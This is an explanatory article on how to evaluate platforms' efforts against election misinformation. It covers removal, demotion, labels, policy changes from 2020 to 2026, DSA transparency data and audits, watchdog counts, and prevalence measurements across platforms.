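# How to judge whether a platform's efforts against election misinformation have worked

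## What platforms do about election falsehoods, and what counts as success

Election misinformation is any false or misleading claim about the running of an election or the validity of its result, whatever the poster's intent. It includes wrong polling dates and genuine footage presented with a false story. On 31 October 2024, for example, a video that seemed to show a Kentucky voting machine switching a vote from Donald Trump to Kamala Harris was spreading on TikTok, where people watched it 6.1 million times. When election officials looked into it, they found that the machine had not switched any votes. The machine printed a paper ballot for the voter to check, and the ballot she finally cast matched her choices. Corbeil and Ferentinos (2026), in *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms*, traced the clip from TikTok to X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads, in seven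 languages.

A platform has three main ways of dealing with a post like that. The first is removal, which means deleting the post or banning the account that published it (banning accounts is also called deplatforming). In December 2020, YouTube announced in *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election* that it would delete, for example, new videos claiming that a presidential candidate had won because of widespread software glitches or counting errors.

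Demotion means leaving the post up but showing or recommending it to fewer people. Under the guidelines that TikTok (2024) released in April of that year, a video with an unverified claim about an election stayed on TikTok but could be excluded from the For You feed, the recommended videos that a user sees on opening the app.

A label is a warning, fact-check or correction attached to a post that stays up. In November 2020, Twitter (now X) labeled posts that claimed victory too early, according to the *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a timeline by Pitt Cyber at the University of Pittsburgh. A community note is a label that users write and rate, and the platform shows it when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

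Platforms often combine measures such as labelling and demotion. Under its 2020 *civic integrity policy update*, Twitter also reduced the visibility of tweets it labelled, so any apparent effect of the labels that autumn could have come from the demotion.

### How the rules changed between 2020 and 2026

For about five weeks after the US presidential election of 3 November 2020, YouTube allowed videos alleging that fraud had decided it because, it said, officials were still finalising the count. On 9 December, YouTube began deleting new videos alleging that widespread fraud or errors had changed the outcome. This was the day after the "safe harbor" deadline, by which states must settle disputes over their results if they want Congress to treat those results as final. YouTube left earlier uploads in place.

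At first, YouTube removed videos that made false claims about the election but did not otherwise penalize the uploaders. It had planned to keep this grace period until Inauguration Day, but ended it on 7 January 2021, the day after the attack on the US Capitol. Tubefilter (2021) reported that any channel posting new false claims about the election would now receive a strike. Three strikes within 90 days can lead YouTube to remove a channel.

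The ban lasted two and a half years. On 2 June 2023, YouTube announced in *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* that it would stop deleting false claims of widespread fraud in 2020 and other past US presidential elections. In autumn 2024 it still barred false claims about Germany's 2021 federal election and three Brazilian presidential elections, according to Popular Science's *YouTube is full of election lies, and no one is stopping it*. In September 2025, YouTube said it would readmit creators it had banned under its election and COVID-19 rules, according to Pitt Cyber.

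Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, began working with outside fact-checking organisations in 2016. If one of them rated a post "false", Meta could label it and show it lower in users' feeds. Meta might also demote a suspected falsehood while the checkers were still reviewing it, as its *Fact-Checked Misinformation* explains. It ended that temporary demotion in August 2024, and in January 2025 it announced that community notes would replace third-party fact-checking in the United States. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a note does not limit who can see a post or how widely people can share it, so the change ended demotions based on fact-checks for American users as well as the professional fact-checking itself. X had already made a similar change. Open Terms Archive's *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy* describes how the company replaced a promise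 to label posts and restrict their reach with a model built around community notes.

By the midterms of 3 November 2026, large platforms' rules mostly covered voting procedures. As of March 2026, YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* prohibited misleading people about when, where and how to vote, false claims about a candidate's legal eligibility (age, citizenship, being alive), and incitement to obstruct the process, such as by telling viewers to create long queues at polling stations. The policy had no clause on past results, though YouTube warns that its list is incomplete. Google, YouTube's owner, restated the part on voting procedures in September in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026).

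Meta (2026) promised to enforce its rules against voter interference, electoral violence and wrong information about when, where and how to vote. It may also reduce the reach of accounts that repeatedly share prohibited misinformation, or remove them. On X, community notes do not affect how widely a post is distributed. X's *Civic Integrity* page describes a separate label that keeps a post out of search results and trends, but the company reserves it for "critical escalations".

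Bluesky (2026), a smaller network, published an unusually clear set of rules two weeks before the vote. It removes false information about when, where or how to vote. If a post presents an unverified claim as fact, for instance that a voting machine has broken down, Bluesky adds a label. It also labels claims of victory made before counting ends, and deletes them if official results show they are false. Users can choose whether posts with the unverified-claim label appear normally, appear behind a warning or are hidden, so a label that only adds a caption for one user can nearly amount to removal for another. Bluesky leaves up satire, predictions and "general statements about the validity of the election", which would presumably include a bare assertion that the election was stolen.

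### What "it worked" can mean

Several steps lie between someone's decision to post a falsehood and any harm to an election. The supply is the amount of misinformation people try to post in a given period. Brouard and Harper (2026) observe in *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* that it often follows the same pattern every cycle. Enforcement is what the platform does to catch some of this misinformation and act on it. Exposure is how often users see what remains, usually counted in views. Some of those users come to believe the claim, and some of the believers act on it by staying at home on polling day, threatening an election official, or storming a legislature.

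A policy can succeed at one of these links and fail at the next. The table shows what success would mean at each link, beside the figures YouTube published on 9 December 2020, the day its ban began.

| Link | What "it worked" would mean | YouTube's figures, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | People try to post fewer falsehoods | None |
| Enforcement | The platform finds what its rules cover and acts on it | Over 8,000 channels and thousands of election videos removed since September |
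| Exposure | Users see fewer falsehoods | Over 77% of removed videos came down before reaching 100 views; "problematic misinformation" made up "a fraction of 1%" of US viewing |
| Belief | Fewer people accept the claim | None |
| Behaviour | Fewer people act on it | None |

YouTube also reported that 88% of the videos in its top ten search results on election topics came from authoritative news sources, and that it had shown its election information panels more than 4.5 billion times. The first figure belongs with measures of exposure, although it concerns good information more than bad. The second counts how often YouTube displayed the panels, whether or not anyone read them.

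*Spreading The Big Lie* (Barrett, 2022) reported that roughly 70 percent of Republican voters told pollsters Joe Biden had not legitimately won, and that this share had held steady since early 2021. YouTube's ban was in force the whole time. The steady share doesn't show that the ban failed, because these voters also heard the claim from politicians and on cable television, and nobody knows what the share would have been had YouTube kept hosting new fraud videos. But there was no large visible drop in belief for any platform to take credit for.

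When YouTube dropped the ban in 2023, it also distinguished between reducing exposure and changing behaviour. It wrote that removal "does curb some misinformation" but could curtail political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". In effect, the company claimed some success at the first and conceded failure at the second, but it gave no figures for either.

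### Enforcement and effect

Audits often confuse whether a platform carried out its policy with whether that policy reduced exposure to election falsehoods.

To check whether a platform enforces a rule, an auditor looks for posts that break it and sees what happened to them. *Broken Promises*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, found baseless fraud videos still appearing on YouTube after the December 2020 ban, including one posted on 10 December under a title beginning "IRREFUTABLE EVIDENCE OF FRAUD". That is a lapse, but a miss on the second day tells us little about the following two years, since YouTube had said that enforcement would "ramp up in the weeks to come". Barrett found a more telling inconsistency in 2022, when TikTok blocked searches for "election fraud" but allowed searches for "ballot trafficking", which led to videos with millions of views. TikTok blocked the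 second phrase after Barrett's team asked about it. By Barrett's account, Twitter stopped enforcing its election rules in March 2021 and didn't resume for 16 months.

The second question needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened over the same period without the policy. Checking posts against the rules can't provide that estimate, and the answers to the two questions can differ in either direction. YouTube could have deleted every new fraud video from 9 December onwards and still left exposure high, because the older videos stayed up and people could keep watching them. Or it could have enforced the ban carelessly and seen exposure fall anyway, because interest in the 2020 count faded once Biden took office.

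A platform can also remove a post too late to stop it from spreading. Corbeil and Ferentinos describe an AI-generated video from a Russian influence operation that targeted James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. (It attacked a candidate, so it falls outside the definition used here, but the mechanics are the same.) The post drew little attention on X for 12 hours, then passed 850,000 views after larger accounts picked it up. X removed the original, which would appear in an enforcement log as one successful removal, but copies are still circulating.

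A platform can also appear to improve by changing its rules. On 2 June 2023, YouTube stopped treating videos that claimed fraud decided the 2020 election as violations. A count of violations would have fallen overnight, even with the same people watching the same videos. Outside evaluators therefore need a definition of misinformation that does not change when the platform's does. Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, used its own definition when it counted 286 YouTube videos with false claims about US elections between May and August 2024, which together had at least 44 million views. Many of those videos probably broke no YouTube rule, so the count is evidence about exposure but provides very little evidence about whether YouTube was enforcing its policy.

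### Who does the judging, and what they can see

Platforms have the most data, including logs of posts they blocked before anyone saw them and views of everything they left up, but they decide what to publish. Three days after the 2026 midterms, YouTube (2026) reported that over 35 million US viewers had watched election-related content on Election Day, but gave no figure for misinformation. Meta's announcement for the same election mentions $30 billion spent on safety and security over a decade and 200 deceptive networks removed since 2017. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, asked the company for a measurable framework for judging its election work. In October, the Board (2026) complained that Meta still cites broad activity counts and has no public metrics that evaluate how effective its enforcement is.

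Watchdog groups rely on publicly visible content, which excludes posts that a platform has already deleted. They can find failures quickly but are badly placed to estimate how common those failures are, partly because they choose where to look. Media Matters took its 286 videos from 30 prominent right-wing channels, so its count cannot show the prevalence of misinformation, meaning its share of everything on YouTube or of everything people watched there.

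Academics can do more with public material, for instance by running accounts that imitate users or by recruiting volunteers to record what a platform shows them. Companies occasionally give them internal access, as Meta did for studies of the 2020 election that began to appear in July 2023. But routine access has shrunk. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that outsiders used to track how public posts spread.

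*Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) analyzes 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms, 1,669 of them about US politics. Meta publishes only a dashboard linking to about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours, so Mantzarlis collected the notes from a fuller data feed behind it. The feed left out every note that didn't win enough support to appear, so the collection cannot show how many misleading posts went without a note, which would be the most useful number to have.

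Regulators are in a stronger position where the law lets them compel disclosure. The European Union's Digital Services Act allows the European Commission to demand internal data from the largest platforms. Lawmakers in the United States were writing letters instead. The *Meta Election Integrity Letter* (2026) from the office of Rep. Kevin Mullin objected in August that Meta had withdrawn fact-checking from American users while continuing it abroad. That objection did not require internal data.

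### Whether removal is a legitimate aim

If a perfect study showed that deleting videos with false claims of election fraud halved the number of people who saw them, Barrett would count that as a success. He recommends that platforms remove provably untrue content, keeping copies for researchers, because removal is a more definitive statement than labelling or demotion. In 2023, YouTube accepted that removal had some effect of this kind but stopped removing such videos anyway, arguing that democracy depends on open debate of political ideas, "even those that are controversial or based on disproven assumptions". They disagree about what a platform owes to speakers who are wrong and to the people who want to hear them, so a better estimate of the fall in views would not bring them closer to agreement.

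Measurement can inform some of the arguments about moderation. Researchers could in principle test YouTube's claim that removing election falsehoods did little to prevent violence. They can also count moderation mistakes. In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, for hours during an early-voting drive. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reported that a Senate candidate in Florida and the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had also faced restrictions that autumn, and that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. The Oversight Board treats wrongful removals and missed falsehoods as two forms of the same failure. In *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, McSherry (2026) assumes that perfect moderation at scale is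 impossible and asks platforms to get reasonably close. A good audit could report how many legitimate posts a policy takes down for every falsehood it stops, though people who accept the same ratio may still disagree about whether it is too high.

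## What takedown counts and official audits can show

Suppose 1,000 false posts about an election appear on a platform in September and the platform removes 500 of them. In October, 2,000 appear and it removes 1,000. The company can truthfully say that its removals doubled, even though it removed half of the false posts in both months and the number left up also doubled, from 500 to 1,000.

A removal count is the number of false posts multiplied by the share that the platform finds and deletes. Someone who sees only the count knows neither number. A thousand removals could mean that 1,100 false posts appeared and the platform missed 100, or that 10,000 appeared and it missed 9,000. A falling count is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that fewer false posts appeared or that the platform caught a smaller share of them.

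| Month | False posts that appear | Removals | Detection rate | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 500 |
| October | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| November | 600 | 540 | 90% | 60 |

November is easily the best month, although removals drop by 46%. A journalist comparing the platform's monthly removal figures might conclude that it had stopped trying. Even the last column is only a rough guide to exposure, since 60 posts from popular accounts can get more views than 1,000 posts that hardly anyone opens.

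### YouTube's figures for autumn 2020

In December 2020, YouTube reported a takedown count of over 8,000 channels terminated since September. The rules it had just listed as being enforced included bans on spam and scams, and it did not make clear how many of the terminated channels had posted about the election.

The claim that over 77% of removed election videos came down before reaching 100 views adds information about speed and audience, but only for the videos YouTube removed. The percentage leaves out any video YouTube never found, however many people watched it.

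One missed video can matter a great deal. Tech Transparency Project's *YouTube Still Awash in False Voter Fraud Claims* (2020), which turned up the "IRREFUTABLE EVIDENCE OF FRAUD" video, also found an interview about supposedly illegal ballots that drew more than 96,000 views in five days. The interview went up on 11 December, after YouTube published its figures, so those figures don't cover it, but it shows how many views a missed video can get. YouTube said only that it had removed "thousands" of election videos. If the number was 5,000, the 3,850 that it caught early had fewer than 385,000 views between them. Four missed videos with as many views as that interview would have about the same total. YouTube also gave no view counts for the other 23%, which could have had 101 views each or a million.

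The largest omission from YouTube's removal figures came from its rules, which permitted fraud claims about the election until 9 December. Tech Transparency Project cites a finding by Transparency.tube, a research project, that videos supporting the idea of election fraud received more than 137 million views in the week of 3 November. The removal figures don't include any of those videos that complied with YouTube's rules at the time.

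YouTube's statement that problematic misinformation made up "a fraction of 1%" of US viewing has a proper denominator, but that denominator is all viewing, including music and games. The same announcement says that election content accounts for only a small portion of watch time. If election videos made up 2% of viewing and misinformation 0.5%, all of it about the election, then a quarter of the time people spent on election videos would have gone to misinformation. YouTube published neither of the numbers needed to rule that out.

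### Violation rates depend on the rules

YouTube has since published a better measure, the violative view rate, which is the percentage of all views that go to videos breaking its rules. YouTube estimates the rate by sampling views and having reviewers check the videos. The rate includes videos that the enforcement system missed, and it gives more weight to videos with more views. In the invented example above, this kind of rate would reflect views of the 1,000 posts left up in October, which the removal count leaves out.

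Like a plain count of violations, though, the share of views that go to violating videos falls when YouTube drops a rule. On 2 June 2023, it dropped its rule against claims that fraud had decided the 2020 election. Suppose reviewers had checked 10,000 views the day before and found that 20 went to violating videos, 8 of them to videos making that claim. Under the new rules, the same 10,000 views would include only 12 violations, and the rate would fall from 0.20% to 0.12%, an apparent improvement of 40%.

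Before its December 2020 ban, YouTube already prohibited claims that fraud had changed the outcome of a "historical" presidential election, which included 2016 but not 2020. The December ban covered claims about 2020 but exempted earlier uploads, so views of a clip posted on 8 December would not have raised the violation rate, but views of an identical copy posted the next day would have.

A platform could keep its figures comparable after a rule change by applying both the old and new definitions to new samples and publishing both rates. It would also need a separate rate for election misinformation. YouTube's violative view rate combines violations of its rules on many subjects, so views of election falsehoods could double without raising the rate if views of, say, violent videos fell slightly.

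### 1.58 billion moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that lets the European Commission demand internal data, also requires large platforms to file a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision in the EU, such as a deletion, demotion or account suspension. The statements go into a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) used the database to examine whether platforms moderated differently around the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024.

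They analysed 1.58 billion statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU filed between 1 March and 31 October 2024, though the figures they give for each platform add up to only about 1.33 billion. TikTok filed 646.1 million, Instagram 300.8 million, Facebook 260.2 million, Pinterest 81.9 million, YouTube 36.3 million, Snapchat 2.3 million, X 628,000 and LinkedIn 293,000.

For each platform they counted the statements per day and calculated the average delay between the publication of a post and the action against it. They then divided the eight months into three phases: before the vote, from the vote until 18 July (when the new Parliament elected the Commission's president), and after that. Within each phase they split the daily figures into a trend, a regularly repeating cycle and leftover noise. The slope of the trend shows whether moderation was rising or falling.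 To see whether the trend was steady, they also calculated a trend strength index:

1 − Var(noise) / Var(trend + noise)

Var is the variance, a measure of how much a series fluctuates. The index is near 1 when the trend dominates and near 0 when the series is mostly noise.

The slope rose between the first phase and the second at six of the eight platforms, most clearly at Facebook, but not at LinkedIn or YouTube. Only Instagram, X, Pinterest and Facebook had a notably steady trend in the second phase. Tessa and colleagues judged these changes modest and concluded that the platforms showed no meaningful sign of adapting to the election. The design is weakest around the vote itself, because the trend analysis omits the four polling days and treats the last weeks of the campaign as part of a 97-day first phase. A large jump would still have been visible in the daily counts, however.

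The researchers found no evidence that the platforms later cleared a backlog of posts from the election. Five platforms took longer to act on posts in late August and early September, which could have meant that they were catching up. But when the researchers plotted the date of each action against the date of the post, they didn't find the cluster of autumn actions against June and July posts that a backlog would have produced.

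They also ran an algorithm to find dates when a series changed abruptly. For the number of statements, the most common dates were 29 June, at five platforms, and 19 July, at three. They suggest that new EU sanctions on Belarus explain the first date and a worldwide computer outage explains the second. These explanations are guesses, because over eight months some news event will fall near almost any date. For example, 19 July was also the day after Parliament's vote on the Commission president.

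LinkedIn's data showed the clearest sign of the election. On 11 September, LinkedIn acted against an unusually large number of comments for election misinformation. Humans made nearly all of these decisions, about 45 days after the comments were published. The researchers could identify this surge because LinkedIn had used the database's category for harm to civic discourse or elections. They could not link any of the seven other large spikes they examined, on various platforms, to the election. Some were clearly about other things, such as fraudulent advertisements on YouTube, but for others the stated reasons were too vague to tell. For example, TikTok's stated reason for a mass suspension of accounts on 10 May was that they had used the service in ways TikTok did not intend.

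Tessa and colleagues leave open two explanations. One is that moderation did not change, either because the platforms thought their normal practice was good enough or because they chose not to adjust it. That fits poorly with the platforms' reports to the EU, which described extra monitoring, dedicated teams and new automated tools for the election. The other is that the platforms did change something, but the change does not show up in the database. A measure that stops a post from spreading without any formal action against it would generate no statement.

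The second reading is hard to dismiss because the records are poor. In the last 100 days of the study, platforms gave the catch-all reason "scope of platform service" for an average of 41% of their statements, compared with 43% when the database opened. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields that might have explained a decision. X reported that it made 99% of its decisions manually, yet it also reported no delay between a post and the action against it. On 10 May, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements in which it reported moderating posts before they were published, though these were only about 0.1% of its statements that day.

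Better record-keeping would solve only part of the problem. Most of the 1.58 billion decisions had nothing to do with elections. If election misinformation accounted for 0.1% of a platform's actions, a tenfold increase in that work would raise the total by less than 1%, well within the normal daily variation. Even a precise count of actions against election falsehoods wouldn't show how many were posted. A steady count could mean that the amount posted and enforcement both stayed the same, or that the amount posted doubled while the detection rate halved.

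### What auditors have concluded about election risks

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. As Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" that their services create, including "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". They must then reduce those risks and undergo independent audits. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The mitigation measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", a standard quoted in DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*

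The platform pays for an audit every year. According to Google, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation. The obligation to assess risks covers elections together with illegal content, public health and the protection of minors, so a platform can receive a "positive" on it even if no one graded its election work separately.

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all their conclusions about assessing and reducing risks. Most opinions were "positive" or "positive with comments", and only X received any negative ones. For Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and the shopping site AliExpress, the auditors declined to give an opinion on the main obligations because the Commission was already investigating the companies. Most of the auditors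 belong to an industry group that had advised this because the Commission might hold evidence that the auditor had not seen.

That left three of the most important platforms for European politics without an audit conclusion in an election year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that later in 2024, TikTok's recommendations appear to have helped lift a once-marginal candidate in Romania, with support from networks of inauthentic accounts. KPMG's audit of TikTok, published around the same time, reached no conclusion on whether the company was managing such risks. The YouTube audit report published by Google (2024) covers 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024, so it stops six days before the European elections began.

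X's auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry advice and gave its opinion despite an open investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its own recommendations, moderation and advertising affected the risks. It also criticised X's policy of demoting borderline posts, which leaves them up but limits their reach. X had listed the policy only as a way to reduce risk, and FTI thought X should also have examined whether leaving those posts up created risk. According to Albert, X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired another firm for the second round, BDO, which gave no opinion on the obligations under investigation.

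Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, using figures from KPMG, reports that across all obligations the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The three kinds of opinion add up to 100% in each year, so the percentages apparently exclude obligations on which the auditor declined to comment. If so, X's change of auditor would have improved the overall figures without any change at X, because it replaced negative opinions with refusals to comment. The second round also added four services, which is another reason not to read the change as a trend in compliance.

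### Do the audits test outcomes?

Official audits mostly test procedures. Albert found that in the first round, auditors checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment, whether it had matched each risk with a measure, and whether its paperwork complied with the law. Auditors can check all of this without knowing how many users saw a false claim about an election. Even FTI's negative opinions on X concerned assessments that X had failed to carry out or produce.

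*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examines EY's audit reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. To audit YouTube's risk assessment, EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk. Its report gives no sign that EY questioned those criteria or estimated any risk itself. EY also stated that it offered no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems. Those systems demote videos, so the audit cannot show whether demoted videos lost any viewers. For the Facebook audit, EY agreed with Meta in advance not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. Where the law used a loose term such as "promptly", EY quoted Meta's definition.

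Holznagel argues that the law requires more of auditors. The Commission's rules require them to analyse whether a platform's measures are effective, and the DSA entitles them to all relevant data. But the same rules also cover at length how the platform reached its conclusions, which gives a cautious auditor an excuse to assess only that. Auditors also have a fair excuse, because nobody has settled how much election misinformation a platform may leave up before its measures count as ineffective. An auditor who picked a threshold would be making policy, and the Commission could later disagree.

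Solarova and colleagues trace the approach to financial auditing, where an auditor can confirm that a control works and reasonably expect it to keep working the same way. Recommendation systems are less predictable, and a platform's own description of them can be wrong. In one study they cite, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who read only TikTok's documentation would learn that it explains its recommendations, but not that these explanations were false. Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users, although the audits they examined concerned advertising, minors and the transparency of recommendations, not elections.

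The procedural audits have some value because they have made public several internal standards that outsiders could previously only guess at. For instance, Holznagel learned from EY's report that Facebook starts suspending people who frequently post clearly illegal content at seven violations in a year, and that the first penalty is a 24-hour block within a country or region. Researchers can test whether Facebook follows such a rule. Auditors could also ask whether the platform ever measured the effect of its election measures, and report if it had not.

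Later reports have not filled the gap. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a review of the second round of risk assessments, called on platforms to disclose measurable indicators so that outsiders could verify whether their measures work. On 1 December 2026, while the third round was still coming out, Scott and Jahangir (2026) wrote in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. One of their examples was TikTok's report that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. This figure has the same defect as YouTube's 2020 figures, because it was unclear whether those were all of the AI-generated videos on the platform or only some of them. The third round is also due to cover, for the first time, the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, whose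 "structural indicators" are meant to measure disinformation itself.

### Watchdog counts have no denominator either

Watchdog groups instead collect falsehoods that a platform failed to remove. In December 2020, the Tech Transparency Project searched YouTube in the days after the new ban and described five videos that it considered violations, four of them from the ban's first two days. It gave view counts for two of the videos, more than 96,000 for an interview and 44,000 for a video billed as "IRREFUTABLE EVIDENCE".

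The five videos that Tech Transparency Project found don't show what share of such videos YouTube removed. Missing only those five would mean that YouTube removed half of them if people uploaded ten that week, but 99.9% if they uploaded 5,000. Tech Transparency Project could not see what YouTube had already deleted and did not report how many videos it looked through. It also had to judge for itself which videos broke the rule. YouTube permitted news coverage and commentary that supplied enough context, and it had put a label under the interview saying that the Electoral College had confirmed Joe Biden as president-elect.

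The search shows that YouTube's enforcement was incomplete. Some of the videos had "voter fraud" in their titles, and the group says it found them easily. YouTube could have found those videos with a keyword search, so the difficulty of detection is a poor excuse for missing them.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, kept a more systematic count for the 2026 midterms. By 26 October, its *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker* had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims on 12 platforms. A week earlier, the tally was 382 appearances of 27 claims, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026).

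The total grew by 13% in a week, but it is a running total, so it can hardly fall. The average number of appearances per claim fell from 14.1 to 13.5 because NewsGuard had added five new claims to its list. An appearance is also a crude measure of exposure, since it counts the same whether a dozen people saw the post or a million did.

X accounted for 55% of the appearances on 19 October, or about 210. X may well have had the worst problem, but these figures aren't enough to rank the platforms. Of the 27 claims, 14 started in a post on X, so a tracker that follows those claims will find many copies there. It will also find more appearances on platforms where posts are easier to search. The tally doesn't include how many posts about the midterms each platform carried, so we can't tell whether these claims made up a larger share of election posts on X than on the other platforms.

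A watchdog could get a denominator by choosing its searches in advance, running them every week and recording every result, true or false. It could then report, for example, that 6 of the first 100 results for "mail-in ballots" contained a false claim, down from 11 a month earlier. The two figures would be comparable, though they would describe only those searches.

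## Measuring how much misinformation users see

Most people who come across a false claim about an election find it in a feed, among posts about other things, rather than through a search. Researchers measure how often this happens by estimating prevalence, the share of content or of views that is misinformation.

An auditor first decides which content to study, then collects as much of it as possible, draws a random sample, labels each post in the sample, and estimates how far the result could be from the truth. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a change on the platform.

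The fullest public attempt so far to measure how much misinformation users see is SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a project led by the French fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. It has measured prevalence twice, in March–April and October 2025. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network, proposed structural indicators for the EU's code of conduct, including prevalence, the sources of disinformation and its audience.

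### Collecting and sampling the posts

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* covered five topics in its October wave: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. The team gathered about 3.3 million posts from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Together the posts had about 18 billion views.

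LinkedIn supplied a random sample of its posts. On the other five platforms, the team had to search for posts, using about 100 terms per language. Half of the terms were neutral, such as "Zelensky" or "migrants". The rest were ambiguous ("vaccine side effects") or typical of misleading posts ("climate scam"). Fact-checkers dropped a term from this second half if its first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation. This rule helps to find misinformation, but it also biases the sample towards it. LinkedIn's low figures may therefore be partly due to the different way its posts were collected.

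A language model then filtered out posts that had nothing to do with public affairs, such as celebrity gossip. The team drew 500 of the remaining posts per platform and country, and a post with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000.

Suppose a platform has 99 accurate posts that get 1,000 views each and one false post that gets 99,000. The false post is only 1% of posts but gets half of all views. If the platform demotes it and its views fall to 11,000, misinformation drops from 50% of views to 10%. An auditor who counted only posts would miss this improvement, because misinformation would still be 1% of posts.

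In symbols, if post *i* has *vᵢ* views, each draw selects it with probability *vᵢ* / Σ*v*. The share of false posts in the sample then estimates

Σ(*fᵢvᵢ*) / Σ*vᵢ*

where *fᵢ* is 1 for a false post and 0 for any other. Nobody has to label all 3.3 million posts to estimate how views divide between true and false ones.

Views are a crude measure of exposure. Platforms define them differently, and a view may mean only that someone scrolled past a post. An average also hides how views are spread among people. If false posts make up 1% of views, it could be that everyone sees one false post in a hundred, or that one user in a hundred sees only false posts and the rest see none.

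### What the percentages are percentages of

Professional fact-checkers sorted the sampled posts into categories. Science Feedback then calculated prevalence as

*M* / (*M* + *C* + *U*)

where *M* is the number of posts containing misinformation, *C* the number of credible posts and *U* the number of unverifiable ones, mostly opinion. The formula leaves out irrelevant and deleted posts. It also leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without saying anything false.

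TikTok's result for October was 25%. The denominator includes only content about public affairs, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of everything people watch on TikTok is false. Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* specifies that its headline figure refers to "public-interest topics". The equivalent line in Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* omits those words, so a reader could easily mistake the number for a share of all TikTok content.

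The choice of denominator may also explain why the SIMODS figure for YouTube, 12.3%, is so far above the "fraction of 1%" of all US viewing that YouTube reported in 2020. If the SIMODS topics accounted for 4% of viewing, 12.3% of that would be about 0.5% of all viewing. (The two figures also come from different years and countries and use different definitions.)

Elections are a small part of SIMODS. National politics, the topic that includes them, accounted for about 12% of the misinformation posts in October, compared with 43% for health. By a rough calculation, the politics share is fewer than 200 posts, or about seven per platform in each country. That is far too few to show whether election misinformation rose or fell on any platform. An election regulator could use the method but would need its own search terms and a much larger sample of election posts.

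Prevalence also differs from "findability", which is the share of misinformation among the results of searches for known falsehoods. TrustLab, a company that ran an earlier pilot of the EU indicators in 2023, measured findability because it had too little data to estimate prevalence. One can change without the other. Barrett found in 2022 that TikTok had blocked searches for "election fraud". This made videos about election fraud harder to find with that phrase, without necessarily changing what appeared in anyone's feed.

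SIMODS falls between the two measures. Science Feedback's claim that its samples "reflect actual user exposure" is too strong, because weighting by views corrects for how many people saw each collected post but can't add popular posts that the search terms missed.

### Results from the two waves

The first-wave figures below come from Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*. The ranges are 95% intervals that account for sampling error and disagreement between fact-checkers. The last two columns count borderline and abusive posts as well as misinformation.

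| Platform | Misinformation, March–April 2025 | Misinformation, October 2025 | With borderline and abusive posts, March–April | With borderline and abusive posts, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% (17.7–22.6) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 34.1% | 43.2% |
| Facebook | 13.4% (11.5–15.4) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 26.8% | 33.6% |
| YouTube | 8.5% (6.9–10.2) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 22.4% | 27.0% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 32.0% | 31.8% |
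| Instagram | 8.0% (6.4–9.4) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 18.8% | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% (1.3–3.2) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 7.5% | 4.1% |

In the second wave, fact-checkers also recorded whether misinformation posts contained AI-generated images or video. The share that did was 24% on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X and 2.6% on Instagram, and there were none in the LinkedIn sample. These are probably underestimates, because the fact-checkers judged by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text. There is no first-wave figure for comparison.

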